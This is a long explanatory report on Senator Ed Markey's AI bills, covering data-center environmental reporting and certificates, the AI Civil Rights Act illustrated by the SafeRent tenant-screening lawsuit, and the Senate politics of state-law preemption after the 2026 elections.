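# Ed Markey's AI legislation in the US Senate: environmental reporting, algorithmic civil rights and state AI laws

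## Ed Markey, the Senate Commerce Committee and his AI bills

Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, has represented Massachusetts in the US Senate since 2013, after more than 36 years in the House of Representatives. His bills on artificial intelligence would make companies report how data centers affect power grids, air and water, and would outlaw discrimination by algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. He has also fought attempts in Congress and the White House to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

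Markey came to AI from communications law. In the House he helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened the telephone and cable businesses to more competition. The act also created E-Rate, a program that discounts internet access for schools and libraries, with deeper discounts in poorer areas. In 1998 he helped write the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act* (Saxena, 2026) recounts this record in its coverage of a speech Markey gave on December 1, 2026 at the National Press Club in Washington. Markey told the audience that Congress faces the same question it faced with broadband: whether everyone will gain from a new technology or only the companies that profit from it. The parallel is closer for E-Rate and COPPA than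 for the 1996 act as a whole. Markey still credits that act with speeding the spread of broadband, but its main purpose was to get companies to compete and invest, while most of his AI bills would place duties on companies.

### How a bill moves through committee

Markey sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The committee handles interstate commerce, communications, transport, consumer protection and science policy. It oversees the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods. Markey also sits on the Environment and Public Works Committee, which covers air and water pollution.

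A new Senate bill is normally referred first to a committee, which the Senate parliamentarian chooses on behalf of the presiding officer according to the bill's main subject. Most bills go no further. To advance one, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose changes and vote on whether to send the text to the full Senate. The chair decides which bills come up, so a chair who dislikes a bill or has other priorities can block it by leaving it off the agenda. Senate rules let a majority of a committee's members call a meeting without the chair's consent, but the chair's own party holds most of the seats and its members rarely use the power. Any unfinished bill lapses when a two-year Congress ends, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

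Having a chair from his own party did not guarantee Markey's AI bills a committee vote. He introduced a bill on AI's environmental costs (S. 3732) in February 2024 and the first version of his AI Civil Rights Act (S. 5152) that September. Both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state. The committee voted on neither, and both lapsed in January 2025. Cantwell did assemble and advance a bipartisan package of bills on AI safety and security in 2024, according to *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the committee's Democrats.

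Once out of committee, a bill needs floor time, which the majority leader controls, and in practice 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any senator can block that by objecting.

Senators who cannot get a bill through this process can try to attach its text to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway, usually the annual defense authorization bill or the spending bills that keep the government open. They can also try budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass tax and spending changes without needing 60 votes, though senators can have a provision struck if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. In 2025 Markey's Republican opponents put a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws into their reconciliation bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

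### Preemption

A moratorium of that kind is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The power comes from the supremacy clause of the Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, with a clause that lists what it displaces. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules. Some federal laws set minimum standards and let states demand more, while others forbid states to go further than the federal standard. A moratorium is unusual because it can displace state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

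Markey has not always opposed preemption. The 1996 act bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service, and COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with the federal rules. Like people who want to override state AI laws, he has objected to a state-by-state patchwork, in an interview recounted in The Next Web's *A US senator has a plan to make AI answer*. Companies object to the cost of complying with many different laws, while Markey worried that a patchwork "would leave too many people exposed". His remedy is to add federal protections and leave the states free to act. In the *AI Accountability Agenda*, the package of bills his office published in July 2026, he argues that Congress should match what the states are doing instead of stopping it.

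### The AI Accountability Agenda

Markey released the agenda on July 10, 2026. He complained that discussion of AI had focused too long on the next breakthrough, when Americans "need answers to what's happening right now". The agenda has six headings, and under most of them his office describes someone already harmed by AI or its infrastructure.

The heading on workers covers employers who use software to watch, discipline and dismiss people. Its example is a 63-year-old Army veteran who drove deliveries for a company that tracked his work and scored it by algorithm. The company fired him by automated email in 2021 and answered his appeal with more automated emails. The heading on children and teenagers addresses chatbots that draw young users into emotional dependence. Senator Markey's office cites a survey in which 64 percent of teenagers reported using chatbots in 2025 and 28 percent reported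 daily use. It also describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot that his mother says groomed him.

On civil rights, the agenda would have companies test for and correct bias in algorithms that help make important decisions about people. On health care, it would protect clinicians who overrule an automated system. In one case, a California nurse with fifteen years in oncology got an automated alert that a patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought the alert was wrong, but hospital rules required her to act on it unless a doctor approved an override. She risked punishment if she was mistaken, so she drew blood from the patient, who did not have sepsis. The energy and environment section covers the electricity use, water use and pollution of data centers, and the last section, on wealth, would tax the investors who gain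 most from the AI boom.

Such stories show that a harm can happen and how, but not how often. Some are also disputed. The mother's account of the chatbot is an allegation, and a developer in Georgia denies that its construction site spoiled a neighbor's well. The heading on wealth has no individual case, only a general description of workers and families who see none of the gains. The sepsis case is perhaps the most useful for judging a remedy, because the hospital's rule was as much at fault as the software, and Markey's bill would change the rule.

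Several of the bills cover much more than AI. The Equal Tax Act would apply to investment income from any source. It would also end the "stepped-up basis", which lets heirs escape tax on gains from before the owner's death. The warehouse bill would restrict speed quotas whether or not an algorithm sets them. COPPA 2.0 would update the 1998 law for the whole internet. Some of the bills would also go through committees other than Commerce, since the Finance Committee handles taxes and the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions handles most labor law.

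The table gives the stage of each bill on July 10, 2026, as Senator Markey's office described it that day.

| Heading | Bill | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | No Robot Bosses Act | Bar employers from relying mainly on automated systems to hire, fire or promote; give workers an appeal to a human | Introduced |
| Workers | Stop Spying Bosses Act | Limit the personal data that employers collect on staff; ban its sale | Introduced |
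| Workers | Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Ban dangerous speed quotas; make companies disclose quotas to workers | Introduced |
| Children and teens | Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban advertising to minors inside chatbots; limit the memory a chatbot can draw on with a minor | Introduced |
| Children and teens | COPPA 2.0 | Ban targeted advertising to minors; let families delete a child's data | Passed the Senate |
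| Civil rights | AI Civil Rights Act | Outlaw discriminatory algorithms in important decisions; require independent audits | Introduced |
| Civil rights | Eliminating BIAS Act | Require a civil rights office in every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI | Introduced |
| Health care | Right to Override Act | Require a human override for AI decisions; protect staff who disagree with an AI recommendation | Introduced |
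| Energy and environment | AI Environmental Impacts Act | Make AI data centers report their energy use and environmental effects | Introduced |
| Energy and environment | Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act | Require a federal certificate before construction of a data center | Discussion draft |
| Wealth | Equal Tax Act | Tax investment income like wages for people making over $1 million | Introduced |

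COPPA 2.0 got furthest, passing by unanimous consent in March 2026. The Next Web described most of the others as stuck. It also reported that, under the draft data center bill, the FCC would issue the certificate. The agency would have to weigh a site's effects on air, water, noise, energy costs, grid reliability, wildlife and the local economy, and consult the Environmental Protection Agency and local zoning boards. The FCC is a communications regulator, so it is an unusual choice for an environmental review, but the Commerce Committee oversees it, which makes referral to Markey's own committee more likely.

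The agenda does not mention catastrophic risk, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but Markey has addressed such risks in other proposals. In 2023 he introduced a bill to prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon through an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The same year he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that the health department assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological weapons. The agenda's focus on workers, children, patients and communities therefore seems to reflect what he chose to put first.

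### The 2026 election and the Commerce chair

AI became an issue in Markey's reelection campaign. After Markey, who is 80, gave a vague answer in a debate when asked whether he used AI tools, his Democratic primary opponent, Representative Seth Moulton, said that not understanding the basics of AI should disqualify a senator. Markey won the primary on September 1 by 65 percent to 35. *The Fight for Serious AI Regulation Just Won a Big Victory* (Nichols, 2026), an article sympathetic to Markey, treats the result as a win for regulation. It also mentions that the campaigns traded accusations about money. Moulton had invested in defense contractors, including an AI firm that works with the US Army, and Markey had the support of a nonprofit that Anthropic backs. Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers and has supported some regulation of its industry, so Markey's contest with "Big Tech"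 is less clear-cut than his slogans suggest.

On November 3 Markey defeated the Republican John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine (WAMC, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*, 2026). He won another six-year term with 63 percent of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*, 2026). The same night, CBS News projected that Democrats would take control of the Senate (*Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, put the new majority at 56 seats (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

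Democrats will therefore take over the committee chairs in January 2027. The outgoing Commerce chair is Ted Cruz of Texas, a leading advocate of preempting state AI laws. By custom the job goes to the senior member of the incoming majority, so Cantwell, now the committee's top Democrat, is expected to get it, though she has not yet been appointed. The day after the vote, OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear who would get which post, and Schumer's list of December 3 covers only party offices.

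Cantwell agrees with Markey about state AI laws, and her office credits her with halting the ten-year moratorium on them. Her recent work, however, has focused more on frontier AI. In September 2026 she and 16 other senators urged President Trump to negotiate with China on limits for the most advanced AI models. The following month, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out her six principles for legislation on "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Markey's bills could fit under "other AI harms", but they would compete with work on catastrophic risks for the committee's time.

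Saxena reports that Markey told his December audience that the midterms had been a referendum on AI and its data centers, and that voters would remain unsatisfied if Congress had nothing to show them in two years. His agenda cites a poll in which 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and another in which 71 percent of Americans thought it was advancing too fast. Neither poll measured whether AI decided anyone's vote, and OPB read the same election as a rebuke of the Trump administration. Fifty-six votes in the Senate are four short of the number needed to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes until his term ends in January 2029. To become law, a Markey bill that Republicans oppose would probably have to be attached to a defense or spending bill that the president wants to sign.

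## Reporting the environmental costs of AI: the bills of 2024 and 2026

The data centers that train and run AI need electricity for their computers and often water to cool them. Many also burn fuel on site, in backup generators or in turbines that supply their main power. Markey's first bill on the subject would have invited companies to report the environmental effects, and his second would require them to. A draft he released in July 2026 would forbid building a large data center without a federal certificate.

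### The 2024 bill

Markey introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024*, S. 3732, on February 1, 2024 with five other Democrats, including Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The bill would have given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) two years to study AI's environmental effects with the Energy Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House science office. The study would have covered the hardware's full life, from mining raw materials to disposal, and the energy used to build and run AI models. It would also have included harms that are severe locally even if small nationally, such as strain on a local grid or water supply.

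NIST would meanwhile have convened a consortium from universities, civil society and industry to settle how to measure AI's environmental impacts. Without a common method, two honest companies can give very different figures for the same model, depending on whether they count idle machines, cooling, or the water used by a distant power plant. With the consortium's advice, NIST would then have built a voluntary reporting system for companies that developed or operated AI. Within four years of enactment, the EPA, the Energy Department and NIST would have sent Congress a joint report with recommendations.

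The study would also have covered benefits, such as AI that saves energy, helps develop renewable power or monitors environmental changes. It would have weighed these against "rebound effects", in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it, which offsets some of the saving.

### What changed in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Markey introduced another bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (S. 4727). Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 9183.

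| | 2024 bill (S. 3732) | 2026 bill (S. 4727) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA study | Within two years | Within one year, with forecasts for the next two, five and ten years |
| Consortium | Academia, civil society and industry | Adds Tribes and local governments, with equal representation for each group |
| Who would report | Any AI developer or operator that volunteers | Every operator of an AI data center, annually |
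| Who would run the system | NIST | EPA |
| Penalty | None | Possible fine if no report arrives within six months of its due date |
| Publication | Online, "with consideration to privileged business information" | Online, except trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Joint report to Congress | Within four years of enactment | Within two years after the EPA finishes the reporting rules |
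| Committee | Commerce | Environment and Public Works |

The sponsors also rewrote the bill's opening findings. In 2026 they dropped a line from the 2024 version that called estimates of AI's environmental effects "currently uncertain". They also replaced the statement that AI's growth had "the potential to greatly increase" energy use with one that it "greatly increases" it.

An operator would report its water use, local air and water pollution, electronic waste, noise, light and sources of electricity, including on-site and backup generation. The EPA would also have to explain how to report "carbon intensity per task", the emissions from a unit of AI work. This figure could be hard to report for an operator that rents out its machines and does not see what customers run on them. An AI developer that only rents capacity would have no duty to report.

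Enforcement is the weakest part of the bill. If an operator sends nothing for six months, the EPA may fine it based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay. If the operator sends an incomplete report, the bill provides only for the agency to "seek corrective action". The bill also sets no deadline for the EPA to write the reporting rules, so an unwilling administration could stall the system before the first report came due. Markey has reason to expect that. His office lists two letters objecting to plans by the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to loosen air-permit rules for data centers.

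The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for business information could also keep secret much of what the bill is meant to reveal. The Supreme Court read the exemption broadly in 2019. A company no longer has to prove that disclosure would hurt it competitively, at least where it keeps the information private and the government has assured it of privacy. Operators that now keep their water use secret could try to claim the exemption on those grounds. The EPA's best answer would be that the bill orders it to collect the reports in a form fit for publication, so operators would struggle to show that they had been assured of privacy.

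The move from NIST to the EPA probably explains the change of committee. Heinrich and Alex Padilla of California, who sponsored the 2024 bill, were not among the original sponsors in 2026, and Senator Markey's office gave no reason when it announced the new version. In August Heinrich introduced his own bill, which would make the largest new electricity users pay for the grid upgrades they need (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*, 2026). His announcement did not mention Markey's bill.

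### Which sites would have to report

S. 4727 would apply to a site, or a group of connected sites, that runs AI and has a rated capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. A 45-megawatt data center would not have to report, no matter how heavily it was used. Two 30-megawatt data centers on adjoining plots would count as one 60-megawatt site and would have to report. If they were at opposite ends of the county, neither would have to report unless they were "otherwise connected", a phrase the bill does not define.

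Running at full load for a year, the 60-megawatt site would use 525,600 megawatt-hours (60 megawatts × 8,760 hours), roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. Its actual use would be lower, because the threshold is based on capacity or peak load and few sites run at full load all year.

Power is also an imperfect guide to local harm. A 45-megawatt site that cools its machines by evaporating water in a dry county could strain its neighbors more than a 60-megawatt site that recirculates its water. Another Senate proposal, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for March 25, would cover the smaller site because it applies to sites of 25 megawatts or more. Operators would report monthly energy and water use, with projections for at least the next five years.

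### How much is already known

Markey and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to assess generative AI's effects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that companies "are generally not reporting details" of their energy and water use. Most published estimates covered the energy used to train a model, few covered water, and nobody could say what share of data centers' electricity went to generative AI. Markey said the findings confirmed "what we have known to be true", that AI harms the climate and communities (Senator Markey's office). GAO was more cautious and called the environmental effects "unknown or unclear", though it supports him on the missing data. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* described the full report as a synthesis of existing data, so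 the same lack of data limited GAO's own assessment.

GAO listed both better reporting and no change as options. It said reporting could be difficult because companies may regard the figures as proprietary, and because AI increasingly shares machines with ordinary computing, which makes its share hard to separate. S. 4727 would partly avoid the second problem by counting the whole site. Site totals would be useful to a town worried about its water, but they would not show researchers how much of the water use was due to AI.

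Some companies have published more since then. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A per-prompt figure is useful for comparing models, but a county can't use it to estimate how much water a nearby data center will draw from the local reservoir.

In the 2026 bill, the sponsors cite the Energy Department as saying that data centers' energy demand had tripled over the past decade and was expected to double or triple by 2028. The difference between doubling and tripling is as large as the industry's starting consumption, a sign of how little is known about its energy use. A resolution in the Congressional Record put US data centers' use at about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to almost 350 of the 60-megawatt sites above at full load.

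The sponsors cite a projection that "hyperscale" facilities, the very large ones run mostly by cloud companies, will consume 16 to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. The upper figure is about 90 million gallons a day, well under 1 percent of what US public water systems supply. So the national total is a poor measure of the problem, which depends on how much water each site takes, from which source and in which month. This is perhaps the best argument for site-by-site reports over another national estimate.

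The evidence on prices is weaker. The sponsors cite federal data to say that household electricity prices rose "as much as 13 percent nationwide" between January and December 2025. Fuel costs, storm repairs, aging equipment and the season also affect prices, so the figure does not show how much data centers contributed. The sponsors also say that prices in "certain places" will rise another 25 percent over five years, but they name no source.

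### Would disclosure change anything?

The argument for requiring disclosure before setting limits is that Congress needs measurements to set sensible ones. Reporting also costs little compared with a data center, and it would let efficient operators prove that they are efficient. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group that endorsed the 2026 bill, argued that communities cannot judge a proposed data center when its developer uses nondisclosure agreements to hide the details.

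The bill would only partly solve Slocum's problem. It would require companies that operate data centers to report, so a town deciding whether to approve one would get last year's figures from similar sites elsewhere. Officials could use those figures to compare a developer's promises with its record, but the nondisclosure agreement on the new project would remain in force.

One precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 to make factories publish their releases of toxic chemicals. Reported releases fell sharply over the next decade. But factories mostly estimated their own figures, and other pollution rules tightened over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to disclosure. Data center operators have a strong reason to care what their neighbors think. In polling by Heatmap News, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center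 near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). Given this opposition, publishing the figures could push companies to save water, or it could just give their opponents better evidence to use against them.

Some of the bill's supporters do not expect disclosure to be enough. Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity called it a "critical first step" toward aggressive action by Congress, and Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists hoped it would inform "rigorous industry requirements". An operator could therefore reasonably see a reporting rule as a step toward limits and oppose it for that reason.

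### The draft certificate

Supporters of immediate binding limits argue that a data center, once built, will run for decades, and that reporting its pollution does not remove it. Markey's discussion draft of July 13, 2026, the Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act, reflects this reasoning. It would require a company planning a data center with demand above 50 megawatts to obtain a certificate from the FCC that construction "will not harm the public interest". The Next Web reported in July that Markey would introduce the bill within weeks, but by early December there was no sign that he had.

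The draft covers any large data center, whether or not it runs AI. It groups sites differently from S. 4727, adding together those with the same owner in the same utility area. The two 30-megawatt sites at opposite ends of the county would therefore need a certificate if one company owned both and they were in the same utility area.

Besides the effects on air, water and power, the FCC would have to consider jobs, tax breaks and any agreement to share benefits with the community. It would check each site every two years and take public comments, and it could fine an operator that no longer met the terms. The certificate would add to state and local rules, which the draft leaves in force. In its summary, Senator Markey's office promises "minimum standards" for energy, environmental and economic impacts, but the draft's certificate section contains only a list of factors to weigh. Without numerical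 standards, two commissions could reach opposite decisions on the same site. The draft also sets no deadline for a decision.

The firmest limits are in the part on electricity, which a different agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, would enforce. It would have a year to issue rules under which data centers:

- pay the full cost of the power plants and lines needed to serve them
- cut or shift their electricity use when the grid is under stress
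- match their peak demand with new renewable power and storage, payments into a clean-energy fund, or improvements to the grid

The last rule would apply to new data centers two years after enactment. Existing ones would have to cover 40 percent of peak demand by 2030, 70 percent by 2035 and all of it after 20 years. The draft would also authorize $850 million a year for five years in grants and other help for monitoring and reducing pollution, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

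Some of the hardest choices are still open. One passage has "hour-by-hour / day-by-day" in brackets as the options for how closely renewable supply must match a data center's electricity use. Under daily matching, a company could cover its midnight consumption with surplus solar power from noon. Under hourly matching, it would need batteries, wind or another source that works at night, which could cost far more.

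Other members of Congress have proposed tighter restrictions than Markey's draft. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a moratorium bill and worked closely on it with the campaign group Food & Water Watch (E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*).

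### The case for building faster

Opponents point out that data centers already need permits. Federal and state law covers emissions from their generators and the wastewater they discharge, local boards control zoning, and state commissions set electricity rates. Operators also pay for their electricity, so they have a strong incentive to use less of it. Opponents argue that another federal certificate would only add years of delay.

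On the Senate floor in September, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, argued for building data centers, which he said support "almost every aspect of modern life" (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). He agreed that companies should pay for the expansion, and warned that if people blame data centers for their bills, construction will slow and "China will gain ground". Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a faster route for data centers that stay off the public grid, so that other customers would not pay for them. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* cautioned that going off the grid may not be realistic for every site. Neither senator was responding to Markey's bills. Ryan Heath of Axios came closer to doing so in 2024, when he welcomed measuring energy use but argued that heavy use by AI "is not inherently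 bad", since AI can also find new materials and save energy elsewhere.

More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others have signed President Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Husted's bill would write parts of it into law, but only require states to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades. Heinrich blocked quick passage and demanded a law "with real teeth". Even a binding version would cover only electricity costs, not water use or pollution. Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) criticized this limit. The argument from existing permits is stronger for water and pollution, but it depends on the permits staying strict, and the EPA has been trying to relax them for data centers.

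### The permitting bill of late 2026

Congress acted first on speed and cost. In September, Heinrich joined another Democrat and two Republicans in introducing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would shorten federal reviews of power lines, pipelines and other large projects. Markey was one of 25 senators who voted against advancing the bill on November 9, according to *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate passed it 62–33 ten days later. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported on December 1 that Congress had approved it.

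The bill directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said this could bring in about $55 billion for transmission over a decade, some $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Environmental groups fear that faster permits will lead to more data centers running on gas (Chow (2026), in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*). Both predictions could come true, since a company can pay its full share of grid costs and still pollute. Heatmap News rejected both the claim of some supporters that the bill would not help data centers at all and the idea that it was an unqualified gift to them.

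One provision that overlaps with S. 4727 would require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, which should narrow the range of national estimates. The sales figures would not include power that a data center generates for itself, or any information on water, air pollution or noise, which Markey's bill would add.

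## The AI Civil Rights Act and the dispute over biased algorithms

Markey's main civil rights bill would also make companies examine and report on themselves, but unlike the environmental reporting bill, it would ban the harm it addresses, discrimination by algorithms. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, S. 3308, on December 2, 2025 with fellow Democrats Cory Booker, Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren and Mazie Hirono. It went to the Commerce Committee.

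Markey and Representative Doris Matsui of California had proposed a narrower bill, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, in 2021 and reintroduced it in 2023. It would have banned discriminatory algorithms on online platforms and required the platforms to explain to users how their algorithms work. It probably would not have covered software that screens tenants for a landlord.

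The 2025 bill differs little from the first version, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act* of 2024, which had Hirono as its only original cosponsor. The 2024 bill would also have created a career track for algorithm auditors at the US Digital Service, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act*, a section-by-section summary from Senator Markey's office. President Trump turned that agency into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, which may explain why the sponsors dropped the idea.

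### What the bill would forbid

A covered algorithm is a process that uses machine learning, AI or a similarly complex technique to take a consequential action or help a person take one. Consequential actions include decisions about jobs, schooling, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, policing, elections and public benefits. The protected characteristics include familiar ones such as race, sex and disability, but also immigration status, limited English proficiency, income level and source of income.

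The bill would apply to developers and deployers, meaning those who use an algorithm commercially. A court that consults a risk score before setting bail would not seem to be a deployer, but the company that built the score would still have a developer's duties. Markey's Eliminating BIAS Act would fill part of this gap by having civil rights offices in federal agencies report to Congress and recommend changes in the law. It would not apply to county courts or city police forces.

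The act would bar developers and deployers from selling or using a covered algorithm in a way that "causes or contributes to" a disparate impact. Suppose a company's tenant-screening algorithm approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. That gap alone would not break the law, because the company could show that the algorithm is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest", such as getting the rent paid. The defense would fail if another method could serve the same interest with a smaller gap, perhaps by ignoring old medical debts.

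Two details favor the plaintiff. The bill presumes that an algorithm is a single practice, so a plaintiff would not have to identify which input caused the gap unless the company proved that the parts can be separated. As written, the bill also does not require the alternative method to work as well as the original. It does not specify who would have to prove that such an alternative exists, so a court would have to decide.

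### The Massachusetts renter

Markey's AI Accountability Agenda describes the case of Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher paid about 69 percent of her rent. In 2021 she applied for an apartment near Boston. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent Score, a number between 200 and 800 that the screening company SafeRent calculates from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, evictions and similar records. Markey's office says she offered references showing 16 years of on-time rent. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

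She and another renter sued in 2022. The fullest public account of her claims is the *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The plaintiffs alleged that the score did not account for vouchers, even though a public agency pays the voucher's share of the rent directly to the landlord. Landlords chose the minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores. The plaintiffs also cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

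The management company objected that these were figures for the general population. SafeRent argued that the complaint had no data on how often these groups were actually refused housing, and that credit history was only one part of its score. Judge Angel Kelley let the discrimination claims proceed. She reasoned that if low credit scores lead to rejections and some groups have lower scores, a disparity is predictable. At that stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

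They never had to prove those facts, because the parties settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million going to the renters' fund and up to $1.1 million to their lawyers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the court specified in its *Final Approval Order* (2024) that the settlement was not an admission of liability. The case is therefore good evidence that a renter can face a score nobody will reconsider, but it does not establish that this score discriminated.

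For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants it knows are using vouchers, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, a civil rights group) or another agreed organization has found the score valid for them. SafeRent can still pass on an applicant's records and an ordinary credit score from another company, so landlords can continue to reject people with poor credit.

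### The same score under S. 3308

SafeRent might first have argued that its formula was too simple to be a covered algorithm. The court described it as an algorithm that weights factors by how well they predict a tenant's performance, which could describe either machine learning or ordinary statistics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could end that argument, because the bill would let it extend coverage to other computational processes by rule.

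Before selling the score, SafeRent would have to make a preliminary evaluation of whether harm was plausible, and a landlord would have to do the same before using it. A company that found no plausible harm would send the FTC its reasons and could go ahead. That finding would be hard to justify for a score that ignored vouchers and relied on credit history, so SafeRent and the landlord would both have to hire an independent auditor.

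The companies would pay for the audit, but the auditor could not have a financial stake in them or have worked on the algorithm. SafeRent's auditor would examine the data behind the score, how SafeRent had tested it on different groups, and what alternatives might do less harm. The landlord's auditor would look at how the score had affected decisions. SafeRent and the landlord would then have to take reasonable steps against any harm the auditors identified, consult the communities affected, and certify that the score was unlikely to cause harm or a disparate impact.

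Giving that certificate might be harder than obeying the ban. The bill defines "harm" to include any more-than-trivial adverse effect based on a protected characteristic, with no exception for effects the company can justify. A score could therefore pass the disparate impact test even though its maker could not certify it. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the same certificate also covers whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

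Within 30 days of an evaluation, each company would send it to the FTC and publish a summary that left out trade secrets. The landlord would check every year whether any harm had occurred. If it had, an auditor would do a full impact assessment, and SafeRent would get a summary. These records could have shown how the score treated real applicants, evidence that Louis's complaint lacked.

The bill would not automatically have given Louis the appeal she asked for. Markey describes an appeal to a human as one of the bill's three main provisions, according to GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025). But the bill leaves it to the FTC to write rules, within two years of enactment, on when and how companies must offer an appeal or let people opt out and have a person decide without the algorithm. The FTC would have to weigh feasibility in both cases,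 so a commission that disliked the law could write narrow rules.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The FTC would enforce the act as it enforces its own consumer protection rules, with up to 500 extra staff and new authority over banks, airlines and nonprofits. State attorneys general could also sue and seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the defendant's average yearly revenue over the previous three years, whichever is greater.

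For a company with $2 billion in average revenue and 1,000 violations, the penalty would be $15 million if calculated per violation and $80 million if calculated as a percentage of revenue, so the higher figure of $80 million would apply. It would stay at $80 million until the number of violations passed 5,333. Read literally, the text would allow that penalty for a single violation.

Individuals could also sue, alone or as a class, and companies could not force them into arbitration through contracts signed before the dispute. A court could award three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages. At $15,000 each, awards to 79 renters would exceed the fund for renters in the SafeRent settlement.

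### The case for a new law

The National Low Income Housing Coalition endorsed the 2024 version (NLIHC, *Senator Markey Introduces “Artificial Intelligence (AI) Civil Rights Act”*, 2024). By that November, another 54 civil rights, labor, disability and other groups had endorsed it, according to a Markey release republished by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (*Senator Markey Celebrates 54 New Endorsements of His Comprehensive AI Civil Rights Legislation*, 2024).

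The main argument for testing algorithms in advance is that the people they harm have difficulty complaining, because rejected applicants rarely see their scores and never see how other people fared. A biased score also affects applicants to every landlord who buys it, not just those at one building, as with a prejudiced manager. By the time someone has enough evidence to sue, thousands of people may have lost homes or jobs.

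Opponents can argue that existing law already forbids this. The Justice Department took that view in Louis's case in January 2023, when it filed a statement supporting her reading of the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination. Damon Smith, then the housing department's top lawyer, said screening policies "are not exempt" just because an algorithm makes the decision. Louis got a settlement without a new statute.

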